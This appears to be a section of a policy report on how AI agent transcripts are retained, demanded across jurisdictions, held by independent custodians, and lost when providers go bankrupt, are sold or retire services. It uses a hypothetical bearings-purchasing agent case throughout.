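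Some countries also require companies to keep logs for a minimum time or to store them locally. In April 2022, CERT-In, India's cybersecurity response agency, ordered companies to keep the logs of their computer systems for a rolling 180 days "within the Indian jurisdiction". Its later guidance allows storage abroad if the company can produce the logs within a reasonable time. The guidance lists logs such as firewall, database and application logs, so a company could probably comply without keeping the full text of an agent's tool replies.

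India's data protection rules, published in November 2025, require personal data, associated traffic data and processing logs to be kept for at least one year. This duty is scheduled to begin in May 2027. The Act behind the rules exempts Indian companies from most of its duties when they process data about people outside India under a contract with a foreign customer. India's central bank requires payment companies to store payment data only in India, though they may also keep a copy of the foreign part of a cross-border payment abroad.

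China's Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to keep network logs for at least six months. Operators of critical infrastructure must also store personal data and "important data" in China, and need a security assessment before sending them abroad. Since March 2024, other companies have needed no special procedure to export non-sensitive personal data about fewer than 100,000 people in a year. Data needed for a contract with the person, such as a flight booking, are also exempt.

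China's 2023 rules on generative AI cover services offered to the public there, so they don't apply to an agent that a company uses only internally. If a public service supplies AI-generated content without a visible label at a user's request, it must keep the related logs for at least six months. China's counterpart to Article 48 is stricter and requires companies to get official approval before they give any data stored in China to a foreign court or police force. If the pump manufacturer's Shanghai office ran its own purchasing agent, a German prosecutor might not be able to get the transcript even if head office wanted to hand it over.

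### A German buyer, an American model and an Indian directory

Suppose the pump manufacturer is German and this time runs the agent loop on its own servers in Germany. It uses a model in OpenAI's European region with Modified Abuse Monitoring and leaves response storage on, which is the default. The supplier directory is in India, and the payment service is German.

| Copy | Main law | Who can demand it | Where duties conflict |
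|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer's transcript, in Germany | GDPR and German law | German police and regulators; American courts if they have jurisdiction over the manufacturer | The GDPR's limit on storage against the need for evidence |
| OpenAI's stored responses, in Europe | GDPR and Irish law; American law through the parent company | Irish police; other EU authorities if e-Evidence applies; American police with a warrant | An American warrant against Article 48; an EU order against the Stored Communications Act |
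| OpenAI's account data and metadata, possibly in the United States | GDPR and American law | The same authorities, with a lower standard for American police | An American demand against Article 48, if the data are personal |
| Directory's search log, in India | Indian law, plus contract terms for any personal data sent from Germany | CERT-In and Indian police; German police through Indian authorities | India's 180-day rule against an instruction to delete |
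| Payment record, in Germany | GDPR and German financial law | German police and BaFin | A request for erasure against accounting duties |

If German prosecutors learn on day 20 that the similarly named company is a fraud, they can get the transcript from the manufacturer under ordinary German law. They would need OpenAI's copy only if they suspected that someone at the manufacturer had altered the transcript. If e-Evidence covers the service, a preservation order served that day would protect the stored responses until day 80, or day 110 if extended. Without the order, OpenAI could delete them after 30 days.

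The Indian log should last longer, but it is slower to obtain. If the directory deletes its log after 180 days and the prosecutors ask for it on day 45, the Indian authorities have 135 days to secure it. DFRLab notes that such requests between governments can take months. The manufacturer could make the request unnecessary with a contract that lets it download its own search history. The directory needs only the search terms, so the manufacturer should also avoid sending the employee's name. Little of the data sent would then fall under the GDPR's transfer rules.

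Civil claims follow another route. OpenAI's *Civil user data requests* requires anyone with a civil demand for data about a user in the European Economic Area or Switzerland to serve it on the Irish company under Irish law and the relevant international rules.

### What the remedies remove

Regional hosting keeps the prompts out of countries the manufacturer didn't choose, and fewer routine transfers depend on the EU–US framework. But the American parent company still controls the stored responses, and the hosting commitment doesn't cover the account data or the Indian directory.

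Customer-managed keys offer more protection for stored text, but American authorities with a warrant could still obtain readable records until the customer withdraws permission to use the key. OpenAI's key feature also works only with the key services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. A customer that uses another service has to sync its keys to one of these, so a German company that wants to avoid American control depends on a second American company. These key services are designed to prevent their own staff from extracting keys, which lowers the risk, but the key is still in an American company's systems.

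Using a European-owned model provider with no American parent removes the most direct way for an American warrant to reach the records. This doesn't help much if the provider has a large American business of its own or rents its servers from an American cloud company that can read the data. Some participants in DFRLab's workshops considered European ownership necessary for real legal autonomy. Others objected that requiring it for ordinary cloud use would raise costs and replace foreign suppliers with European ones that can't yet match their scale. The EU's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act tries to accommodate both views by setting four levels of assurance, from data residency to full European ownership and control.

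The higher levels make sense for a defence ministry but probably not for an order of bearings. OpenAI receives few government requests for content, and an ordinary manufacturer is unlikely to be the subject of one. The manufacturer would usually do better to focus on the Indian directory, whose log it can't control and may need.

If the manufacturer ran a downloadable model on its own servers, OpenAI would have no copy of the records, including the metadata. The directory and the payment service would still have theirs, and an American court could still demand the transcript if the manufacturer had a branch in the United States. The supplier would also have no outside copy of the model's output to check the manufacturer's record against.

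## Depositing records with an independent custodian

After the purchasing agent's mistake, the manufacturer may control the only full record of what went wrong, while the unpaid supplier has no copy. Ezell and colleagues note that developers have little incentive to share some of what they learn about incidents with outsiders, and a deployer facing a claim has even less. One possible solution is escrow, in which the manufacturer deposits its records, or the keys to them, with an independent party that releases them only on agreed conditions.

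### What a deposit has to achieve

The deposit has to happen before anyone has a reason to change the record. If the manufacturer deposits the transcript on day 45, after the supplier complains, it has had six weeks to edit the contents. *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026) proposes a limit of five minutes between capturing an action and submitting the record. The proposal is a non-binding Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards.

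The deposit also has to be complete, since a transcript without the directory's reply from step 60 would omit the most likely cause of the error. It also has to be readable years later, which requires the decryption keys and an explanation of the file format. IETF's *Verifiable ACRs* (2026), another draft, defines a common format for agent conversations so that they remain useful as evidence when they pass from one holder to the next.

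The parties should agree in advance on the terms for releasing records, because a manufacturer that is already a defendant is unlikely to offer generous terms. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends that agreements between companies whose agents deal with each other name the arbitrators and the standards of evidence. The supplier would also need a right to enforce the custody contract, since it probably didn't sign it.

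Four designs try to meet these conditions:

| Design | Deposit | Storage | Request | Release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full record | The platform sends the transcript | The custodian can read it | The supplier gives the custodian the order number, date and amount | The custodian hands over the relevant steps |
| Split keys | The platform sends an encrypted transcript and gives three parties a share of the key | The custodian can't read it alone | The supplier applies to the custodian, which asks another share-holder to agree | Two parties combine their shares and decrypt the relevant steps |
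| Fingerprints | The platform sends a hash of each step | The custodian keeps the hashes and the manufacturer keeps the text | The supplier asks both for what they hold | The supplier checks the text against the hashes |
| Sealed environment | The platform sends an encrypted transcript | Only an approved program on protected hardware can decrypt it | The supplier submits a question | The program returns an answer but not the text |

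### A custodian that holds everything

Depositing the full record helps the supplier most. When the supplier complains, the custodian can suspend deletion the same day, notify the manufacturer, and give it perhaps ten days to object. The custodian can then release the directory's reply, the agent's choice of payee and the payment instruction, after removing the competitors' quotes. If the manufacturer objects, the arbitrator decides.

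Emirdag requires a custodian with no financial or operational interest in the agent's behaviour, and warns that the protection against tampering is void if the same company operates the agent and keeps the evidence. The orchestration platform's vendor would therefore be a poor custodian, as would the model provider, whose model may have picked the wrong company.

Under data protection law, if the custodian is only the manufacturer's processor, it would have to delete personal data at the manufacturer's request, which would defeat the purpose of the deposit. A custodian able to refuse is probably a controller of its copy, so it would need its own legal basis for keeping the data and would have to answer requests from employees named in the transcripts.

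Emirdag's definition of custody excludes liability for the transactions that the records describe. This is reasonable, because a company that only stores the records shouldn't have to pay when a transaction goes wrong. But the contract should make the custodian liable for losing a record, altering it or releasing it to the wrong person. Damages for a lost record are hard to calculate because nobody can tell what it would have proved, so a fixed sum for each lost record, backed by insurance, may work better.

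*An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, an IETF draft (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026), describes a simpler alternative in which agents send their records to each other's stores over the connection they already use. If the supplier had its own agent, it would have a copy of whatever the two agents exchanged, but not of the directory's reply, because its agent would have taken no part in that search.

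### Two keys out of three

In a two-of-three scheme, three parties each hold a share of the key. Any two can rebuild the key together, but one party alone can learn nothing about it from its share. Suppose the key is the number 42. The platform draws a line that starts at 42 and rises by a random amount, say 7, at each step. It gives the manufacturer the first point (49), the custodian the second (56) and the regulator the third (63). Any two of them can work out the line and where it starts, but a single point fits a line from any starting number. Real schemes use much larger numbers and arithmetic that wraps around.

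The platform encrypts the transcript, sends the file to the custodian, distributes the shares and destroys the original key. If the supplier later makes a credible claim, the custodian and the regulator can open the file without the manufacturer's consent. Because opening the file takes two shares, any two parties can also make the record unreadable by destroying theirs.

| What happens | Result |
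|---|---|
| The manufacturer refuses | The custodian and the regulator can open the record |
| The custodian refuses | The manufacturer and the regulator have enough shares, but they need another copy of the file |
| The regulator refuses | The custodian needs the manufacturer's share, so a manufacturer at fault can block release |
| The manufacturer and the custodian collude | They can destroy their shares, and then nobody can read the record |
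| The custodian and the regulator collude | They can read the manufacturer's business records without its knowledge |
| The manufacturer and the regulator collude | They can open the record without the custodian's approval if they have a copy of the file |

A regulator's refusal is probably the most likely of these problems, since few regulators would want to join a dispute about bearings. For commercial claims, it would be better for an arbitrator to hold the third share. Someone other than the custodian should also keep a copy of the encrypted file in case the custodian closes.

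Splitting the key protects against both accidents and theft. If each of the three parties independently has a 2% chance of losing its share during the retention period, the chance that at least two lose theirs is about 0.1%. A single key-holder would have a 2% chance of losing the key, and a scheme that needed all three shares would have about a 6% chance of failing.

The custodian can't read the file, so it also can't tell whether the manufacturer has deposited a blank one. The share-holders could open a random sample to check. If 5% of the deposits were blank, a sample of 50 would include at least one blank file about 92% of the time. A sample would probably miss a single blank file, and it wouldn't expose a false transcript that looked plausible.

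Each run should have its own key, so that opening the bearings transcript doesn't expose a month of other orders. *TRUST* (2026), a proposal for auditing AI reasoning, goes further by encrypting each step separately and giving an auditor the keys only to the assigned step and those immediately before it. *EigenAI* (2026) describes a system that replaces its keys periodically and does not reconstruct retired ones. That limits the damage from stolen key shares, but an escrow service with the same rule would have to re-encrypt its old deposits before retiring their keys or lose access to them.

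China has built a similar split for agents' identities, though not for their activity records. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) describes a national system, planned for launch in the third quarter of 2026, in which the Ministry of Public Security knows who a person is and the State Information Center knows which agent belongs to which pseudonym. Neither body can identify an agent's owner alone, but a state that can compel both can. Cryptographic shares have the same weakness if all the holders are in one jurisdiction, as He, Shan and colleagues point out. A German court could order two German share-holders to open the bearings record. Holders in different countries would be harder to compel, but the supplier might also wait longer for the record to be opened.

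### Fingerprints and what they prove

A custodian that receives only hashes never sees the supplier's prices or the employee's prompts. Emirdag's custodian receives hashes of the agent's input, output and reasoning, with optional summaries, so the manufacturer still has to keep the text. Kühlewind and Birkholz want record formats to allow deposits that contain only a hash.

If the manufacturer refuses to produce the directory's reply or has deleted it, the deposited hash proves only that some text existed at that time. Anyone who can see the deposits can also tell when and how often the agent acts, even though they contain only hashes.

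The custodian can also hold a checkpoint, a single hash that covers every log entry up to a certain moment, like the top hash of PunkGo's log. The checkpoint would show if a manufacturer later rewrote step 60, or if the log was cut off before that moment. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) acknowledges that, after a break-in, its own design can detect such a cut only if copies exist on another machine.

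A checkpoint can't show that the log was complete to begin with. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves this by comparing two possible histories. In the bearings case, the agent might have made only one payment, or it might also have made a second that its log left out. The manufacturer would deposit the same entries either way, so the custodian would hold the same checkpoint, and no test of the deposit could distinguish the two histories.

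Numbering the records, which Emirdag requires and Mahale also proposes, doesn't solve this, because the numbers will show no gap if the software never records the second payment.

Zhao cites an experiment in which the software running an agent kept a log about itself, protected by a chain of hashes. Researchers introduced 28 omissions and fabrications. The chain flagged none of them, while a log kept outside that software flagged all 28 because it recorded events independently. A custodian that only stored what the agent's software sent it would probably have missed all 28 too.

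A deposit can therefore support a claim of completeness only if someone other than the manufacturer writes part of it. Kühlewind and Birkholz propose that each participant record its own side of an interaction, with a shared identifier to link the records. The directory would deposit its reply and the payment service a record of its payment, and an auditor could compare them with the manufacturer's transcript. In their draft, a record can be accompanied by an attestation, which shows where it came from and what software was running, and by a receipt from a public log, which shows that it existed at a certain time. Neither helps if a service refuses to record what happened or if all the participants collude, and the draft leaves both problems unsolved.

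Disproving a claim takes much less evidence than supporting one. Suppose the manufacturer claims that a manager approved every payment. One authentic payment and a complete approval log that doesn't contain it disprove the claim, even if most of the other records are missing. The supplier may therefore need only a few records, as long as they come from more than one company.

*Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes that each service an agent calls sign a receipt, encrypt it so that only the agent's owner can read it, and publish it in a public log. The owner can then detect a platform that falsifies its transcript. This protects the manufacturer from its platform but gives the supplier little protection, because the supplier can't decrypt the receipts. If the owner loses the key, nobody can read the old receipts. Figuera acknowledges that services currently have no reason to issue receipts.

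### Asking questions of a sealed record

A custodian could also keep the records on the kind of protected hardware that providers could use to monitor for misuse. The supplier could then ask whether the directory's reply included the correct account number and get a yes or no without seeing anyone's prices. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), the hardware's signed statement is evidence that the system started with the approved software. The statement doesn't show whether the records are true.

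In the nearest working examples, evaluators test AI models rather than examine agent records. Google DeepMind (2026) describes a pilot in which outside evaluators tested a Gemini model without seeing its weights (the numbers that make up the model), and Google couldn't see their test questions. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* identifies the evaluators as AVERI and Singapore's AI safety institute, and the model as Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and Marino, 2025) proposes a similar arrangement for model providers and auditors that don't trust each other.

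*Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) suggests that researchers could use OpenMined's software to find trends in user logs. It also warns that a model's owner could delete logs before an audit, so under this design the logs still need to be deposited early with an independent custodian.

Like secure multi-party computation, a sealed environment suits questions about many runs, such as whether a hiring agent favours men. It is less useful for finding out why one agent made one mistake, because an investigator often has to read the text before knowing what to ask. Unlimited questions would also reveal confidential details. A competitor could find any price under €10,000 to the nearest cent with 20 yes-or-no questions, because 20 answers can distinguish just over a million prices (2²⁰). The custodian therefore has to limit the number and kind of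 questions.

### What exists in 2026

As of December 2026, no large-scale independent custodian for agent records seems to exist, though there are draft standards, pilots and a few small services.

On 6 July 2026, the IETF declined a request for a session on agent auditing, according to the history page of *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026). Kühlewind and Birkholz published a new version of their draft in September, but it remains an individual proposal. Emirdag's draft was due to expire on 15 October. Another draft on the IETF site describes a registry of agent events that issues signed checkpoints. It adds independent witnesses so that users don't have to trust the registry.

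The services on offer do only part of a custodian's job. ArkForge's *Evidence of what your AI agents sent and received* describes a service that forwards an agent's calls to other services, returns a proof of each call, and later registers the proofs in a public log in batches. Until a batch closes, only ArkForge vouches for its proofs. ProvenRail's *Verifiable agent observability* describes off-site storage that reveals deletions, but customers on the free plan don't get timestamps from an independent authority. Zorz (2026), in *Halo-record*, describes open-source software for running an audit trail that the vendor can't edit and the customer can verify. None of the three describes how a stranger like the bearings supplier could request a record.

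Financial regulation already has a similar system. Since 2014, EU law has generally required both sides of a derivatives trade, such as a bet on an exchange rate, to report it to a trade repository by the next working day. The repository must keep each report for at least ten years after the contract ends and give regulators direct access. The reporting firms pay the repository's fees, which by law must be related to its costs.

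Even supervised repositories can be unreliable. In 2016, the European Securities and Markets Authority fined DTCC Derivatives Repository €64,000 after the delay in regulators' access to new data had grown from two days to 62. Trade repositories' fees are a poor guide to what storing agent records would cost, because a trade report is a form with fixed fields, while a transcript may contain anything the agent read. These repositories also mainly serve regulators, so they don't have to judge requests from injured companies.

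### Theft, cost, capture and delay

A custodian with many clients would be an attractive target for thieves. *Separating Disclosure from Authorization* (2026), which describes a system now in a few private pilots, warns that audit logs collect a company's most heavily regulated data in the component that is hardest to change. A custodian that held 1.8 million full transcripts would add about €900,000 a year in expected harm, based on the theft figures assumed earlier. If a thief had to break into two of three independent parties, each holding a share and facing the same 5% risk, the figure would fall to about €130,000.

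Splitting keys protects less against subpoenas, because a court may be able to order both organisations holding them to cooperate, though either could contest the order. The manufacturer can reduce both risks by depositing full transcripts only for runs that involve a payment, and only hashes for the rest. The custodian can also destroy the keys when the retention period ends. *Agent Flight Recorder* cautions that destroying the key to a single event achieves nothing if software can recalculate that key from a master key, and that erasing records this way may not satisfy the GDPR in every case.

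Most of the cost of custody comes from handling requests. Storing the new content of those 1.8 million runs costs about $40 a month at list prices. But if one run in 1,000 led to a request, a platform with 10,000 runs a day would generate 3,650 requests a year. At two hours each, they would keep about four people busy full time. That expense would be hard to justify for small purchases, so a sensible contract would set a minimum claim or charge a fee that the custodian refunds if the claim succeeds. Hash deposits avoid most of the expense because the custodian has nothing confidential to review.

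Preventing a custodian from favoring the clients who pay it may be harder. The manufacturer chooses the custodian and pays its bill, and a custodian known for releasing records quickly could lose business to one that finds reasons to refuse. A legal duty to deposit records would help only if the manufacturer couldn't pick the most lenient custodian. An industry body or an insurer could choose instead, and the custodian could publish how many requests it receives, grants and refuses. Shi and DiFranzo recommend that anyone who verifies an agent's record disclose how separate they are from the agent's operator, including any assumptions they share. A custodian's disclosure should include the share of its income that comes from each large client.

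The last objection is that the custodian would release records too slowly. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* states that its dispute procedures work only at human speed, and the bearings money could be gone within a day. Escrow can't recover the money, but as soon as the supplier complains, the custodian can preserve the record and send proof that a deposit exists, without deciding who is right. The supplier can then safely wait a few weeks for the text, unless it also needs logs from companies that delete them after 30 days. The custodian should therefore forward the preservation request to those companies the same day.

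## What happens to records when a provider closes, is sold or retires a service

A retention period is reliable only while the provider and the service continue to operate. If the provider goes bankrupt, an agent's records may be sold to the highest bidder, or lost when nobody pays for storage. After a takeover, the buyer may keep the records or leave them to be deleted. A financially healthy company can also shut down the only service that could retrieve them.

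### When the holder runs out of money

American companies mostly go bankrupt under Chapter 11 or Chapter 7 of the Bankruptcy Code. Under Chapter 11, the managers usually stay in charge while a court supervises a rescue or a sale. Under Chapter 7, a trustee takes over, sells whatever has value and closes the business.

When a provider goes bankrupt, whoever takes charge of it controls the stored records but generally gets only the rights the company had. If an orchestration platform could use a pump manufacturer's transcripts only to provide its service, the platform's trustee shouldn't be able to sell them for advertising. But the trustee can reject the contract and stop the service. The manufacturer would then have a claim for damages as an unsecured creditor, and unsecured creditors often recover very little.

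Section 363 of the Code gives consumers some extra protection if the company had a policy against transferring their personal information to outsiders when it filed. The company can then sell the information only if the sale is consistent with the policy, or if the court approves the sale after a hearing and the appointment of a consumer privacy ombudsman, who advises the court on what customers could lose. A company can avoid this restriction by writing a policy that allows a transfer to a buyer. The rule covers only details people gave to get something for personal, family or household use, so it wouldn't protect the employee who ordered bearings at work.

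A bankruptcy filing generally stops a cloud host from cutting off the company over debts from before the filing. Storage bills incurred afterward take priority over most older debts, but they still go unpaid if no money is left. The trustee can abandon property that costs more to keep than it is worth, which probably includes old agent transcripts. The Bankruptcy Code has no special rule for agent records, as it does for medical records. If a bankrupt healthcare business can't afford to store patient records, the trustee must publish a notice, try to reach each patient, and wait a year before destroying unclaimed records.

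### The Character.AI auction

Character Technologies, which makes the chatbot app Character.AI, filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). KQED's *Your Chatbot Just Went Bankrupt. What Happens Now to Your User Data?* reports that the company's chief executive blamed legal costs, difficulty making a profit and investors' worries about lawsuits. Character.AI offers companion chatbots, but a company that stored consumers' agent histories would face the same bankruptcy rules.

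Character.AI put its users' chats up for sale, along with IP addresses and the risk scores it had assigned to flagged users. The chats came from more than 21 million American accounts, including over 2.1 million registered to minors, according to Giella in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*. Constantin (2026), in *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*, quotes the company's privacy policy: "We do not sell personal information for monetary consideration."

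*Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026) reports that the company argued its policy already allowed the transfer. That argument and the company's promise to users could both be true in a narrow legal sense, because California's privacy law doesn't count a transfer as a sale of data if a buyer takes over the business in a bankruptcy and uses the data consistently with that law. Few users would have understood the promise that way, and California's attorney general called the planned sale illegal.

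On 30 October the judge encouraged Character.ai to consider an ombudsman but didn't require one. The court later ordered the appointment after a coalition of states urged it to (Nguyen, 2026, *Keeping Kids Safe*). The draft sale contract had omitted all nine conditions that 39 states and the District of Columbia wanted (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*). *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the $10 million contract signed on 16 November called for a court order moving the chats "without requiring any further consent of any third parties". It adds that the company's privacy assurances would lapse at closing and that the buyer made no privacy commitments for afterwards.

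The same bidder, Smirks and Pangs, won the auction with a bid of over $32 million. According to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), adults' chats will move with the platform so that adults can keep using their accounts, but minors' accounts and data will not. The court still has to approve the sale at a hearing on 7 and 8 December.

The court could attach conditions to the sale of Character.AI. When the genetic testing company 23andMe went bankrupt in 2025, a court approved its $305 million sale to a non-profit led by the company's co-founder. The non-profit agreed to keep the existing privacy policy and honour customers' deletion requests. A similar condition would address the states' complaint that Character.AI's buyer could ignore such requests.

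Excluding minors' accounts from the sale protects their privacy, but their chats are also evidence that someone needs to keep. Families have sued Character.AI over children's suicides and self-harm, and 46 states and territories are investigating the company. Unless the court orders otherwise, the minors' records will presumably stay with a bankrupt company that has sold its business. The buyer has little incentive to preserve evidence in the adults' chats either, since the contract calls for a finding that it isn't liable for past conversations. The court could require the company to set aside money for storage before the sale closes.

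### When another company buys the holder

If a buyer acquires the shares of the company that holds the records, that company remains the same legal entity and is still bound by its contracts and privacy promises. In a merger, the surviving company generally inherits them. But a buyer of selected assets takes on only the contracts it agrees to take.

Privacy law restricts what a buyer can do with the records. The US Federal Trade Commission considers that breaking the promises under which a company collected data can be an unfair or deceptive practice. Under the GDPR, a buyer can't use personal data for a purpose incompatible with the original one. A buyer that takes over an orchestration platform's contracts is still a processor for most of the transcripts, so it needs the customers' instructions to use them.

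A takeover can also leave the records with no new owner. Humanloop ran a service that companies used to log and evaluate their AI applications. In a July 2025 email, reproduced by BillinghamJ in *Tell HN*, it told customers that it expected to be acquired and would close its platform on 8 September. It offered export tools and planned to remove all customer data from its servers and backups soon after the closure. Humanloop (2025) announced publicly on 13 August that it was joining Anthropic, so a customer that had missed the email had 26 days to export its logs.

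Anthropic hired Humanloop's founders and several engineers but didn't acquire its assets (Bowden, 2025, *Anthropic Welcomes Humanloop Leadership and Talent to Its Team*). Deleting the logs protected customers' privacy better than selling them would have. But a customer that hadn't exported its logs and discovered an agent's mistake on 20 September would have had no logs to examine.

The records of a failed deployer can go to a buyer too. Some firms that wind up failed start-ups now sell the start-ups' code and workspace data to AI labs. If the pump manufacturer failed, a buyer could get its agent transcripts, which might include the supplier's prices and the employee's prompts. The supplier's contract should therefore limit what the manufacturer can do with the supplier's data, including in a sale.

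### When a provider retires a service

OpenAI's Assistants API let developers build agents whose instructions and conversation histories stayed on OpenAI's servers. OpenAI promised a migration guide that would let developers "preserve all their data", according to an early statement quoted in *Are they deprecating the Assistants API?* on its developer forum. It gave formal notice on 26 August 2025 and shut the API down exactly a year later. By June 2026, it had ruled out an automated tool for moving old conversations, according to its *Assistants migration guide*. Since the shutdown, OpenAI has told developers to use the messages they stored themselves.

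A year was enough time for developers who knew they used the interface, but some didn't know. In *Recovering an Assistant's instructions after the Assistants API shutdown* (2026), a developer describes losing the instructions for a help bot. Someone who has since left had created the bot by hand in OpenAI's dashboard years earlier, and nobody had kept a copy of the instructions in version control. Every attempt to retrieve them returned an error, although the bot's document index was still readable. Another developer complained that OpenAI had announced the end of the interface by email without warning that customers would lose their content. A third found the missing instructions in tracing logs that his company had been sending to Langfuse.

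An error message after the Assistants API shutdown doesn't prove that OpenAI deleted the data. OpenAI still states in its data documentation that it keeps objects from this API indefinitely unless the customer deletes them. If it kept them after the shutdown, OpenAI may hold histories that customers can no longer retrieve through the API but a court could still demand. OpenAI should say whether it deleted the data and, if not, how customers can get it or have it erased.

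OpenAI was clearer when it closed its video app, Sora. According to OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*, users could export their content, and OpenAI would permanently delete the rest after any final export period.

Companies that build on a retiring service can shorten the notice their own customers get. OpenWidget, which supplies website chat assistants, turned off its connection to OpenAI's Assistants service a day before OpenAI shut the service down, and told customers to export their chat histories from OpenAI. OpenWidget's notice, *Our OpenAI Assistants Integration Is Going Away* (2026), was last updated on 19 August, six days before the connection ended.

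Moving to the recommended replacement may not help for long. OpenAI suggested turning each assistant's instructions into a reusable prompt, but it scheduled reusable prompts to end on 30 November, 96 days after the end of the Assistants API. It gave 180 days' notice for Agent Builder, another of its agent products, according to its *Deprecations*.

One developer on the forum suggested blocking the service a week early but leaving the data readable, so that anyone whose software breaks has time to export it. OpenAI similarly made its evaluation tools read-only before their shutdown date.

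### Records that survive but can't be used

A record can remain intact on a provider's server but become unreadable because its encryption key is gone. If a customer permanently loses or revokes its key, the data is irretrievable by design, according to OpenAI's *EKM Technical FAQ*. Attaching a new key doesn't restore it. A customer that wants to stop using customer-managed keys also can't keep its old data in place and has to start a new workspace.

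A deployer could therefore lose access to its records at OpenAI if it goes bankrupt or is sold. If a bankrupt deployer stops paying for its key-management service, it could lose the key. If a buyer replaces the deployer's key with one in its own cloud account, OpenAI treats the change as a revocation, and the older records become inaccessible. The buyer should export the records before replacing the key.

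Moving records to a new format can lose information even when the migration succeeds. OpenAI's Assistants API kept a conversation's messages in a thread and the agent's tool calls in separate records called run steps. OpenAI's sample code for moving a thread copied only the text and images in its messages. If a purchasing agent's records were moved this way, the new copy would include the employee's request and the agent's final answer, but not the agent's calls to the supplier directory and the payment service.

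Identifiers that can no longer be looked up cause a similar problem. Suppose an exported transcript lists the requester only as user 8841 and cites a document by the platform's internal number. If the platform's user list and document store are gone, the manufacturer may not be able to tell who asked for the order or what the agent read.

The records may also outlast the model. Ku and Siddiqui distinguish between what a system decided, on what basis, and what it would have decided if something had been different. Good records can show the first two, but testing the third requires a model that still runs. In the bearings case, the manufacturer might want to test whether the model would have paid the right company if the directory had listed that company first. Providers often retire a model within two years of its release, and the date can depend on the host. For example, Anthropic retired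 Claude Sonnet 3.7 from its own services in February 2026, but the model had a later shutdown date on Google Cloud.

Even the original model can't reliably reproduce its explanation of a decision. Ku and Siddiqui analysed an experiment in which two Llama models each decided the same 50 cases three times, at the setting that minimises randomness. The decision varied in only 2 of the 100 combinations of model and case, but the wording of the reasons varied in 40. An investigator should therefore repeat any test many times and shouldn't treat a newly generated reason as a copy of the original.

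### Terms to agree before anything goes wrong

A deployer's most reliable protection is to export each run as soon as it ends. This has become easier with hosted agents. Since October 2026, OpenAI has let customers of its Agents API retrieve a single turn's messages and tool calls without listing the whole session. The export should be in a documented format such as JSON and include the transcript, the system prompt and a table that translates internal identifiers. The deployer should regularly open a few exported runs without the platform's software to check that they are complete.

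The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, gives customers of cloud services a right to leave. It probably covers a hosted agent platform, even one based outside the EU, if it serves EU customers. The contract must include:

- a notice period of no more than two months before switching starts
- a transition of no more than 30 days, which the provider can extend to seven months if it shows that 30 days is technically unfeasible
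- at least 30 more days to retrieve data after the transition
- deletion of the customer's data once the retrieval period has ended

The provider must let customers export their inputs and outputs and the related metadata. It can exclude trade secrets about how its service works, which might include the platform's system prompt, but has to list the excluded categories in the contract. From 12 January 2027 it can't charge for switching.

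These rules work well when a customer leaves a solvent provider, but a bankrupt one may lack the money or staff to follow them. The contract should therefore require immediate export of the records if the provider becomes insolvent, announces a sale or retires a feature, with at least 90 days of read-only access if the provider can still offer it. Records or keys held in escrow would survive even if the provider could do none of this.

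A legal hold also needs to survive a change of owner. A buyer that isn't told about the hold may delete the records on its normal schedule. The seller should give the buyer a list of active holds, and the sale contract should require the buyer to honour them. In a bankruptcy, the parties to a dispute can ask the court to put that duty in the sale order.

### The purchasing agent's platform fails on day 90

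The bearings supplier complained on day 45. On day 90, the American company that runs the orchestration platform files for Chapter 7 bankruptcy. The model provider's log expired after 30 days, so the platform may hold the only full transcript outside the manufacturer.

| What the manufacturer did | What it has after the platform fails |
|---|---|
| Exported every run when it ended | The full transcript, dating from before the dispute |
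| Exported the run on day 45 | The transcript, if the platform still had it; the supplier may ask whether anyone changed it first |
| Told the platform to preserve the run but didn't export it | A preserved transcript, if the trustee keeps the system running and cooperates |
| Did nothing | Its purchase and payment entries, and whatever it can still get from the directory and the payment service |

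Starting the Data Act's switching process on day 45 might not have been enough. With a full two months' notice, the transition would begin around day 105 and could last until day 135, and the extra retrieval period would then run until day 165. The manufacturer should have used the platform's ordinary export function on the day the complaint arrived. If the dispute reaches an American federal court, the judge may ask whether it was reasonable to rely on the platform to preserve evidence for another 45 days.

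If the manufacturer has no copy on day 90, it should write to the trustee the same day, identify the session, and ask for the transcript before anyone shuts the servers down. It should also ask the cloud host not to delete the platform's data, although the host will probably refuse to give records to anyone but its customer. If the trustee refuses or doesn't answer, the manufacturer can ask the bankruptcy court for an order.

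Customers may get the trustee's cooperation most quickly by offering to pay. At the list prices used earlier, storing the whole archive costs between $40 and $4,040 a month, but the trustee also needs someone who knows how to run the export. If 200 of the platform's customers paid $100 each, the $20,000 could probably pay an engineer to stay for a month.

The supplier is in a weaker position because it has no contract with the platform and may not hear about the bankruptcy until the archive is gone. It should ask for the records of the directory's reply and the agent's choice of payee when it first complains, while the manufacturer can still export them.
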